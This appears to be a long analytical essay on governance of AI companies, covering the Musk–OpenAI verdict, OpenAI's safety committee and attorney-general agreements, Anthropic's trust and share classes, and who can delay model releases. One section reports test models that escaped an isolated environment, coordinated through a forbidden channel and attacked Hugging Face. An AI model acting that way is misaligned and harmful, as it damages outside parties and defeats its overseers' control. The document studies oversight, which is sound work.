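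OpenAI's lead lawyer called this a substantive decision because, he said, the jury had accepted that Musk held back his claims to use against a competitor. The decision concerned what Musk knew and when, and did not settle whether his gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had departed from its purpose or whether its leaders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense.

Even a complete victory for Musk would have settled little about restraint, because he complained about who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it, not about how fast it built or released its models. A court could have returned every dollar to the nonprofit without deciding whether its charitable purpose ever required it to delay building or releasing a model.

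Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that the appeal might be hard to win, Fortune (2026) reports. She had already said in court that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, and appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported that xAI's separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI had reached the Ninth Circuit. On the charity case, it reported only that Musk had vowed to appeal.

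If he wins an appeal on timing, that will probably lead to more litigation about the charitable trust, not a ruling on what the purpose requires. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were not parties to his case, and its dismissal does not stop them from bringing their own.

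## Nonprofits and trusts that control AI companies

Musk could not get a court to examine OpenAI's charitable purpose, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had already obtained promises about it without a trial. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for a long list of conditions. Those conditions keep OpenAI's nonprofit as a mission guardian, a person or body that can override investors or choose directors to protect a company's mission. Anthropic's mission guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

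OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust each sit above a public benefit corporation, whose directors by default only have to balance the mission against profit and other interests. OpenAI's charter limits what directors may consider in safety decisions. Anthropic leaves its directors' duties unchanged but gives outsiders a large say in choosing them.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Under OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded health, education and science, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review two months earlier, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit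 in control, and OpenAI agreed in 2025.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's terms for OpenAI's restructuring are in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and those of Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings are nearly the same. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of stock in OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) that gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create new shares that carry votes for directors.

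Investors can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they could use this power against directors they consider too committed to the mission. The threat looks fairly modest. The foundation owned about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, so if votes are proportional to shares, investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes to remove a director over the foundation's objection. The foundation would also choose the replacements.

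### The mission-only rule

The PBC's charter requires the board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The same rule applies to the foundation's safety committee.

This rule is much stricter than ordinary balancing. In the earlier example, a PBC's board that gave outsiders' losses only 5% of the weight of stockholders' losses could lawfully release the model. OpenAI's directors could not justify a release that way, because they cannot give stockholders' losses any weight on a safety issue. Directors of an ordinary company risk an accusation of bad faith if their minutes record that they put the public ahead of profit. Under this rule, OpenAI's directors would run that risk if their minutes recorded that they released a model to protect revenue.

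But the rule does not settle whether directors should delay releasing a model. The mission is to benefit humanity, so they can still consider the patients who would go without better diagnoses, and the chance that a careless rival would take the lead. They can also consider revenue, on OpenAI's argument that it needs money to stay at the frontier. The rule seems to exclude profit only as an end, so directors who want to release a model will usually be able to describe the revenue as a means to the mission.

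Because the foundation owns shares in the PBC, a delay that costs the PBC money also leaves the foundation with less to spend on charity. Read literally, the rule forbids directors to count that loss, because the foundation is a stockholder. A looser reading would let them count it, because the money would have served the mission. The literal reading seems better, since the looser one would let directors count about a quarter of any commercial loss as a loss for humanity.

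An investor might also challenge the rule itself. Section 365 makes balancing a statutory duty, which a charter cannot normally cancel. The attorneys general rely on section 141(a), which lets a charter vary the board's usual authority. No court appears to have ruled on the conflict, though a court would have little sympathy for investors who bought their shares after OpenAI adopted the rule.

### What counts as a safety issue

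The rule's strength depends on what counts as "safety and security issues", a phrase the agreement barely defines. It includes everything the safety committee does in that role. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase beyond that, according to the September update from the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026).

A decision to release a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing mass harm is obviously a safety issue, but many of the decisions that lead up to it are less obviously so. The September update cites a press report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. The board could consider the savings for stockholders if it treated a choice like that as engineering, but not if it treated it as a safety issue. It could also classify the start date of a larger training run, the budget for monitoring,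 or a contract with the Pentagon either way. In 2025, Not For Private Gain also called it unfortunate that the rule did not expressly cover lobbying, which a company can use to fight laws that would make it more careful.

Whoever classifies decisions as "safety" or "commercial" has a good deal of power, and the agreement does not assign that task to anyone. The PBC must grant the safety committee its rights through a separate contract, which may address this, but OpenAI has not published that contract.

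### The safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, not the public benefit corporation (PBC). Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and receives the information its directors get. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including" halting a release, even when a model complies with the company's own risk thresholds.

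The agreement describes the committee's power in two ways that do not quite match. One passage refers to an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety, and another confirms the committee's authority to halt releases. If the members are still deliberating when the company wants to release a model, the company must wait if it needs their approval, but can go ahead if they only have the power to halt releases.

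OpenAI's own rules look more like the weaker version. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, and then Sam Altman or a delegate decides, as Stokel-Walker reports. But the framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial also suggests that the committee does more than react to problems. He said it had formally requested a delay twice, and many other times had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

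That testimony is the best evidence that the arrangement works. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

The committee's power to stop a training run is less clear. The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", and a pause in training could be one of the safeguards it requires. But the agreement mentions halting only in connection with a release.

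### The Hugging Face incident and the September complaints

This gap matters because OpenAI's most serious known incident happened before any release. In July 2026 the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report and press coverage, reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 joined the attack.

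OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. A week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police.

At each point, somebody could have stopped a test, but the committee had no release to halt. The public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation.

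The September update assesses each condition in the agreements and rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of three. One is the mission-only rule, because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The evidence is rather thin, because the rule restricts what directors consider, and the attack shows poor monitoring and bad judgement by staff, not that any director weighed revenue against safety. The attack would be better evidence in a claim about oversight.

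The criticism about resources is stronger. The PBC must give the foundation the people and services it reasonably needs, and the foundation's view prevails if the two disagree. Yet the campaign found no sign that the foundation had staff to oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors, the foundation had no chief executive, and the hires it had announced were mostly for making grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. A committee without staff has to rely on what the company's managers choose to tell it, which, according to the stockholders' complaint, is what went wrong at Blue Bell. The foundation's directors could fix this by asking for staff, so they share the blame if the committee has none.

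The third complaint is that too many directors have business ties to OpenAI for the PBC's board to have an independent majority.

The campaign also objects that OpenAI now has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop further development of any model that reaches a critical level of dangerous capability. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and it omits this commitment. Only the second framework is clearly enforceable under SB 53. Directors who knowingly let the company break the older commitment might therefore be violating only company policy, which would make a claim under the duty of oversight much harder to win.

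### The same people on both boards

The foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors would be a stronger check if the two boards had different members. In early September 2026, nine of the foundation's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they would have to remove themselves to dismiss that board for recklessness.

These directors owe the foundation loyalty to its mission, but when they act for the PBC they must, on most matters, balance the mission and profit. They must take annual training on the difference from the PBC's compliance officer and outside lawyers. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who serve on both boards will find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

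According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, who joined in July, run companies that are large customers. The agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide whether a director's outside interests matter.

The mission-only rule gives directors who sit on both boards the same duty on each whenever safety is at stake, so following it leaves them with no divided loyalty. However, a director who breaks the rule will probably break it on both boards at once.

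OpenAI does not appear to have published a direct reply to the complaints, but it has dealt with one of them. The agreement gave the foundation until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who serves only on its own board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded a nonprofit research centre on the subject. He joined the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He also advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he will stay out of anything that concerns OpenAI. His appointment gives the committee a member who can question the safety staff on technical points. After it, nine of the foundation's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

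The foundation also has a financial reason to hurry. It will receive extra shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Tenfold growth over 15 years is about 17% a year, so a single six-month delay should not matter much unless the price is close to the target near the deadline. Repeated delays, however, could cost the foundation those shares.

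### How the agreement could change

Neither OpenAI nor California can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. But the foundation's board may decide to give up its special stock and the control that comes with it. It has to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a serious reduction in its own rights.

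An attorney general who is notified and objects has no veto, and would have to negotiate or go to court. In court, the attorney general could argue from *Oberly v. Kirby* that giving up control is a palpable threat to the charity's goals. That argument seems fairly strong, but the attorney general would have to be willing to make it.

The pressure to renegotiate the deal with the attorneys general may come from OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of a good price, it "wouldn't surprise" him if the company asked them to modify the deal.

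### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic has a trust whose five trustees select directors and advise the company's board and leadership. The trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and have no financial stake in the company. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees.

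*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that the company regarded the trust as a modest experiment, and that a large enough majority of stockholders could overrule the trustees if it went wrong. The required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

Anthropic described a different balance of power in the prospectus for its stock-market listing in November 2026. It now has five classes of shares.

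| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | A single share that elects and removes certain directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |
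| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none | Yes |

Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Any four of them can therefore outvote all public investors combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Investors who think the company is being too cautious can sell their shares or sue, but they can't change the board.

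This makes Anthropic's founders unusually free to delay a model, and just as free to release one.

### The seventh seat

*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, and that other shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay expects the founders to control this committee. Press reports usually state that the trust appoints four directors, which is roughly right but omits the most important detail, the consent requirement.

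Listed companies normally need independent directors on such a committee. But Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over its board. KSL reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The exemption therefore lets a founder limit the trust's control of the board.

On its own, the trust can count on choosing three of the seven directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the company would have to go to the effort of removing directors and "may not be able to remove a majority". The three directors the trust chooses owe the ordinary duties of a PBC's directors and can vote against the trustees' wishes. The trustees' remedy is to replace them, which may come too late to affect a particular release.

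The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Unlike OpenAI's committee, it belongs to the board that oversees the business.

### Ending the trust

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. The blog thezvi also concludes from its reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and adds that employees' special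 votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

This design protects the trust from investors better than the 2023 design did, because investors cannot end the trust without the founders' agreement. If the founders are united in wanting to end it, the trust is poorly protected, though any one of them can prevent this by refusing.

The people who could form Tallarita's alliance have a lot of money at stake. NPR puts each co-founder's holding at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined holding at about $232 billion. If a six-month delay cost Anthropic 2% of its value, the same percentage the company in the earlier example lost, its employees would lose about $4.6 billion and each founder at least $400 million. The founders have committed to give away 80% of their wealth, so charities would bear about $320 million of each founder's loss and the founder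 $80 million. The trustees would be better judges of a costly delay because they would lose nothing, but they have the fewest votes in the dispute.

The trust should gain power as founders leave. Once most of them have gone, the Class F share disappears, and thezvi predicts that the trust will then run the company. The board will also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which companies once used to slow takeovers. But the blog also says the founders will probably keep control beyond the period in which Anthropic expects AI to transform the world, so the trust may gain full power only after the most dangerous decisions.

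### The warning to investors

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic went further in an early version, warning that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

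Investors who bought Anthropic's shares after reading the warning would find it hard to claim that a delay betrayed them.

In its filing, Anthropic warns investors that the board may hold back a model, but the warning does not oblige the board to do so. Companies write such warnings mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Thezvi reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Soon after the listing, Anthropic decided to delay its next training run, which counts somewhat against that reading.

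### Who may stop a training run or a release?

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that Anthropic's prospectus shows who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Stokel-Walker, however, finds that the prospectus does not make clear who has the final say.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk reports and share them with the board and the trust, according to a summary in Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. Those officers can presumably hold a model back, but the trust has no power to order them to do so. The policy requires the board and trust to approve certain risk reports, but there seems to be no general rule that anyone outside management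 must agree before a release.

OpenAI has the clearer arrangement for halting releases, because its agreement with California names a body outside management that can halt one. Neither company has a public document that expressly gives a named outside body the power to stop a training run. The boards could still stop a run, since directors can overrule any officer, but only if someone tells them there is a decision to make.

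### The six-month delay at both companies

Suppose the safety staff at each company produce the one-in-a-thousand estimate from the earlier hypothetical and ask for a six-month delay that would cost $10 billion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Altman or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can then order a delay | The foundation's safety committee, or a majority of the PBC's board | A majority of the board |
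| What they may weigh | The mission only | Stockholders' finances, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who can remove them | The foundation's board; investors can also remove up to a third of the PBC's directors a year | The trust, for three directors; the founders, for three; the trust and the nominating committee together, for the seventh |

If the chief executive agrees with the safety staff, the delay is fairly secure at both companies. OpenAI's investors would need their two-thirds vote to remove even a few directors. Anthropic's public investors could not win a vote while the founders voted together. At either company, the chief executive would mostly have to persuade colleagues who own shares and could leave for a competitor.

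If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to release the model, the safety staff have to get their estimate to Kolter's committee. The committee can decide to wait without anyone else's agreement, and it can ignore the $10 billion that stockholders would lose. Altman could then appeal to the foundation's board. A board normally chooses the members of its own committees, so the directors could probably replace those who voted to wait. To weaken the committee's authority instead, they would have to notify California's attorney general in advance. Any of this would look terrible if it became public, and the attorney general could argue in court that the directors had put money ahead of the charity's mission. But most of the directors who would hear Altman's appeal also run the PBC, and in 2023 employees' threat to leave was enough to make the board reverse its decision to fire him.

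Anthropic's safety staff would have to persuade four of the seven directors to wait, and each director is allowed to consider the $10 billion. If the trust's three directors vote to wait and the founders' three vote to release, the seventh director decides. If that director votes to release, the trustees can protest and replace their own three directors, but those directors will still have only three votes.

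If the seventh director votes to wait, the delay stands, and the board can replace a chief executive who defies it. The founders cannot remove any of those four directors on their own. They could try to dissolve the trust, but that would require the votes of all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders. A founder who privately agreed with the safety staff could block it by refusing to sign. A 4–3 vote for delay at Anthropic would therefore be quite hard to reverse, and the main difficulty would be getting the fourth vote.

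Finally, the executives and directors might all want to release the model. At OpenAI, the attorneys general could still act, because they can enforce the agreements and the charity's purpose. They would first have to learn about the risk estimate. Bonta's office can meet senior PBC staff every quarter and members of a foundation committee twice a year, but the California agreement doesn't require OpenAI to report a disputed estimate before a launch. The attorneys general would then have to show that the directors had considered something other than the mission, which would be difficult if the minutes mentioned only helping patients and the danger of careless rivals.

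At Anthropic, the trustees could replace three directors and, as advisers, argue for waiting. Stockholders could sue the board for failing to balance competing interests, but the PBC statute's safe harbour would probably protect it. No public official has an agreement with Anthropic like those California and Delaware have with OpenAI. If the seven founders and the seventh director all wanted to release the model, the trust could not stop them, though it could make the decision embarrassing.

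## Whether mission-bound boards hold back too little or too much

A trust or foundation with the legal power to restrain a company still has to be willing to use that power, and to use it well. Scholars disagree about how these bodies are likely to fail. Some expect them to give in to commercial pressure and restrain the company too little. Others warn that people who answer to nobody may restrain it too much, and even bring about the outcome they were trying to prevent.

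### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that many shareholders care about more than money and that companies ought to respect this. They say companies often don't because of "amoral drift", their term for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments over time.

The process starts when a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make it more profitable by running it in a "dirty" way. Shareholders may dislike the harm this would do, but they weigh it only to the extent that they feel responsible for it, and in a large company one person's shares almost never decide whether a bid succeeds. Suppose a shareholder would gain $500 by selling but would give up $2,000 to keep the company clean. If the chance that their shares decide the outcome is 1 in 10,000, the harm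 counts for only 20 cents against the $500. So they all sell, although all of them would have preferred the company to stay clean.

Directors can anticipate this, so they adopt the dirty strategy themselves to avoid losing control to a dirty bidder. Hart and Zingales think the same can happen without a bidder, because directors believe they have a duty to maximise shareholder value.

Their remedies take power away from scattered shareholders, for example by giving founders extra votes or putting a charitable foundation's board in charge. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done something like this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that scattered shareholders were the wrong people to guard against.

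The chapter's greater concern is "superstakeholders", meaning indispensable employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits. A young AI company can rarely pay top researchers and cloud-computing providers enough in cash, so it pays them partly in shares. The shares give them the same reason as investors to want the company to grow, but they can also cripple it by leaving or cutting off its computing power. Ordinary employees have some reason to fear a risky strategy because they might lose their jobs if it fails, but AI researchers with valuable shares and plenty of other job offers have much less reason to fear it.

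This fits what happened at OpenAI in 2023, when employees and Microsoft forced the board to take Altman back. During the crisis, some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. A sale of employees' shares that closed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The chapter's account of people's motives is speculative, by its own description, but the financial incentive was certainly large.

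Drift of this kind is hard to prevent. A company could give employees more shares if it met its safety goals, but someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted could not be trusted to do it. Shares that employees receive after three years also do little to discourage them from creating risks that take longer to appear. The company could also borrow money that it has to repay only if it abandons its mission. That would make drifting expensive, but few investors would want to lend on those terms.

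The chapter also finds a gap in how Anthropic's trust is enforced. According to the company's legal advisers, some stockholders can sue the trustees. They might well sue trustees who damaged the company, but they would be very unlikely to sue over a release that was unsafe and profitable.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 made the original kind of drift less likely, because the founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters and a bidder cannot succeed by winning over all the other shareholders. Employees can still exert pressure by leaving, although those who sell most of their shares will have less reason to object to a delay.

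### How Ben & Jerry's guardians lost

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that guardians may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter argue that a mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company cannot easily tie a guardian's pay to it the way it can tie a manager's pay to profit. Instead, the company insulates guardians from investors and hopes they will do the right thing. If the guardians also choose their own successors, nobody can correct them when they misread the mission or misjudge how much power they have. They may then provoke a fight with the people who control the money and staff, and lose. Fried and Reiter call the result "double trouble" because investors suffer and the mission is set back.

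Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, is their main example. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed to keep a separate board for the subsidiary. Nine of its 11 seats went to independent directors who chose one another. The board had primary responsibility for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

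The board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about 20 years, and the board seems to have won at least one of them. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, and Unilever kept it open after the directors objected that closing it would violate the social mission.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew the licence of the Israeli company that made and sold its products there. Unilever had opposed the decision. Israeli law barred the licensee from refusing customers because of where they lived, so Ben & Jerry's would probably have had to leave Israel altogether. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly objected that it had not approved the promise.

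At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee, whose licence was about to expire, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the Hebrew brand name, so that he could sell the ice cream there permanently.

The board sued Unilever and settled in December 2022, obtaining $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and a promise to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. By 2024 the two sides were back in court over whether Unilever had complied with the settlement. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified three of the independent directors, including the chair, and the others resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these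 changes.

The directors had the power to refuse a new licence, but Unilever controlled the assets and bypassed the board. A safety committee could be bypassed in the same way if it blocked the release of an AI model and the company then gave a copy to a partner that had no such committee. To be effective, guardians need a say over licences and transfers as well as the company's own releases.

### What two failures can prove

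It is less clear how much the boycott dispute cost Unilever's investors. Fried and Reiter say the company lost almost $10 billion in market value in a very short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results in July 2021, and in early 2022 it angered investors with a failed attempt to buy a large consumer-health business. The dispute surely caused some of the loss, but nobody has shown how much.

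*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, gives a rival account of who was to blame. It uses Ben & Jerry's to show what can happen to a subsidiary with a social purpose when nothing restrains its parent company. On that view, the board had too little power. Both accounts fit Fried and Reiter's facts, and the choice between them depends largely on whether one thinks the board's decision was a reasonable interpretation of its mission. Fried and Reiter think it was not, because the founding documents described the mission as nonpartisan and focused on matters such as sustainability and farming. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

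OpenAI's 2023 crisis is their only other example of double trouble. Fried told Gioino that the directors had not trusted Altman to run a safe company, but that afterwards he was still there and the directors and researchers who cared most about safety were gone. However, the company's own investigators attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, so it is debatable whether the directors were pursuing their mission too aggressively. Nobody knows how safe OpenAI would have become if the board had not fired Altman.

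Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they concede that they found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. They count Anthropic's guardians as only partly insulated. They exclude the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, whose controlling trust and foundation need the business to make money, as well as Patagonia and Bosch, which have no profit-seeking outside investors.

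Two cases are too few to estimate precisely how often these arrangements break down. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before it broke down in public, and OpenAI's lasted about four and a half years after the company first took in investors. That is two breakdowns in 25.5 years, or about 8% a year. But even if the risk were constant and the same at every company, those results would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to more than 20% a year. A board could expect to last a century at 1%, but only five years at 20%.

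The cases are still useful because they show that this kind of failure is possible and how it happens. They are much weaker evidence of how often a future AI board will fail this way, and the authors do not expect it to happen at OpenAI soon. They think its current directors are more likely to let growth override the mission, because rivals have caught up, engineers could take a cancelled project elsewhere, and the foundation's wealth depends on the company's success. In the short run, they therefore predict much the same thing as the drift theorists.

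They were more optimistic about Anthropic, where a large enough majority of stockholders could dismiss the trustees. They called this a "kill switch" and thought the threat of it would keep the trustees reasonable but also make them more likely to do too little. The paper dates from May 2026, before the listing, and stockholders now need the agreement of all seven founders to use the switch. Trustees who want to keep their positions therefore have more reason to fear annoying the founders than annoying investors.

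### Comparing three AI companies

Lévesque compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which describe their missions in similar terms but have different legal forms. OpenAI's form has changed twice, from a nonprofit to a hybrid that capped investors' profits and then to a public benefit corporation. If legal form matters, the three companies should behave differently, and OpenAI's behaviour should have changed as its form did.

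Her report, published on 19 November 2026, finds that the companies all end up following the market and settle any conflict with their missions in favour of their financial interests. She thinks this is because AI is so expensive to build that they have to keep raising money. Even with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

This supports the theory of amoral drift, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of legal form. Founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose an unusual structure, so any difference between Anthropic and Google could come from the people rather than the structure. The three companies also compete for the same customers and staff. If one company's caution or haste spreads to the others, they will look alike even if their structures matter. Alphabet also has huge profits from its other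 businesses, so the need to raise money cannot fully explain Google DeepMind's behavior.

Her conclusion is also hard to test. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 looks like a counterexample. A defender of Lévesque's view could answer that a scandal would have cost OpenAI more than the delay, so money and mission did not really conflict. That may be true, but if every cautious decision can be explained as profitable, no decision could count against the theory. The best evidence would be a delay that clearly cost a company a great deal, with records showing that its directors expected the loss.

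### What directors do when they have a choice

The business judgment rule gives directors of ordinary companies a good deal of freedom. *Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility* (Rose 2007) reports an experiment in which 34 experienced directors chose between profit and the interests of other people in cases where the harmful option was legal. Thirty-one were willing to take actions such as cutting down a mature forest or releasing a dangerous but unregulated toxin if it would increase profits. They recognised the ethical problem but believed the law required them to put shareholders' wealth first.

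They were partly right about the law, but the business judgment rule would have given them more freedom than they thought. The experiment was small and the decisions were hypothetical, so it cannot show how often real boards behave like this. But it suggests that changing a board's legal duties could change its decisions even if nobody ever sued, because directors try to do what they think the law expects of them. A mission-only rule like OpenAI's might therefore be more effective at guiding directors' decisions than at holding them liable in court.

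For *Shareholders and Stakeholders* (2011), Renée Adams, Amir Licht and Lilach Sagiv surveyed directors and chief executives of listed Swedish companies about their personal values and how they would decide scenarios based on well-known court cases, in which shareholders' interests conflicted with those of other groups. People who cared more about power, achievement and independence tended to side with shareholders, while those who scored higher on "universalism", a concern for the welfare of everyone and of nature, tended to side with the other groups. The study shows only a correlation, it relies on what people said they would do, and Swedish boards differ from American ones. Still, it suggests that two boards with identical duties could reach opposite decisions about the same model, so the right to choose directors may matter more than the wording of their duties.

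In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined the terms of more than 100 sales of listed companies to private equity firms in states whose statutes let directors consider employees, communities and other groups. The companies' leaders negotiated large gains for shareholders and often benefited personally. But they obtained hardly any protection for employees against later layoffs, or for the other groups that the statutes mention.

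This is probably the strongest evidence that permission is not enough, because these leaders had bargaining power and the law allowed them to use it on other people's behalf. But a sale is an unusually hard test. Shareholders have to approve it, the executives may be about to receive large payments, and the directors will soon be gone, whereas a board deciding whether to postpone a model will have to live with the consequences. Directors who would not give up a dollar of the sale price to prevent layoffs might also give up a great deal to prevent mass deaths.

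### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, is more direct evidence about restraint in an AI company. Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the start would move from November to January at the earliest. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing extremely fast since the summer and that companies had to slow down so that risk prevention could keep up.

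Anthropic wanted better alignment and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. Reassigning senior leaders takes them off other work, which suggests that the company was doing more than changing the release date.

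Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly who made the decision. Amodei announced it for the company, and no public account appears to describe a board vote or action by the trust. But the directors did know about it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus of 26 October, which said the company had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. Federal law requires most of a company's directors to sign such a filing, so five weeks before the announcement, a majority of the board had at least signed a document that described the delay.

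Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news, according to Tech Trenches. Because the delay had been disclosed earlier, careful investors already knew about it, so the rise cannot simply have been their reaction to it. Tech Trenches adds that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. At most, the rise shows that reminding investors of the delay did not frighten them.

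Outsiders cannot check how long the delay is because they never saw the original schedule. Tech Trenches still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble. It also notes that the company released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. The delay affected a future product, while the products bringing in revenue came out on time.

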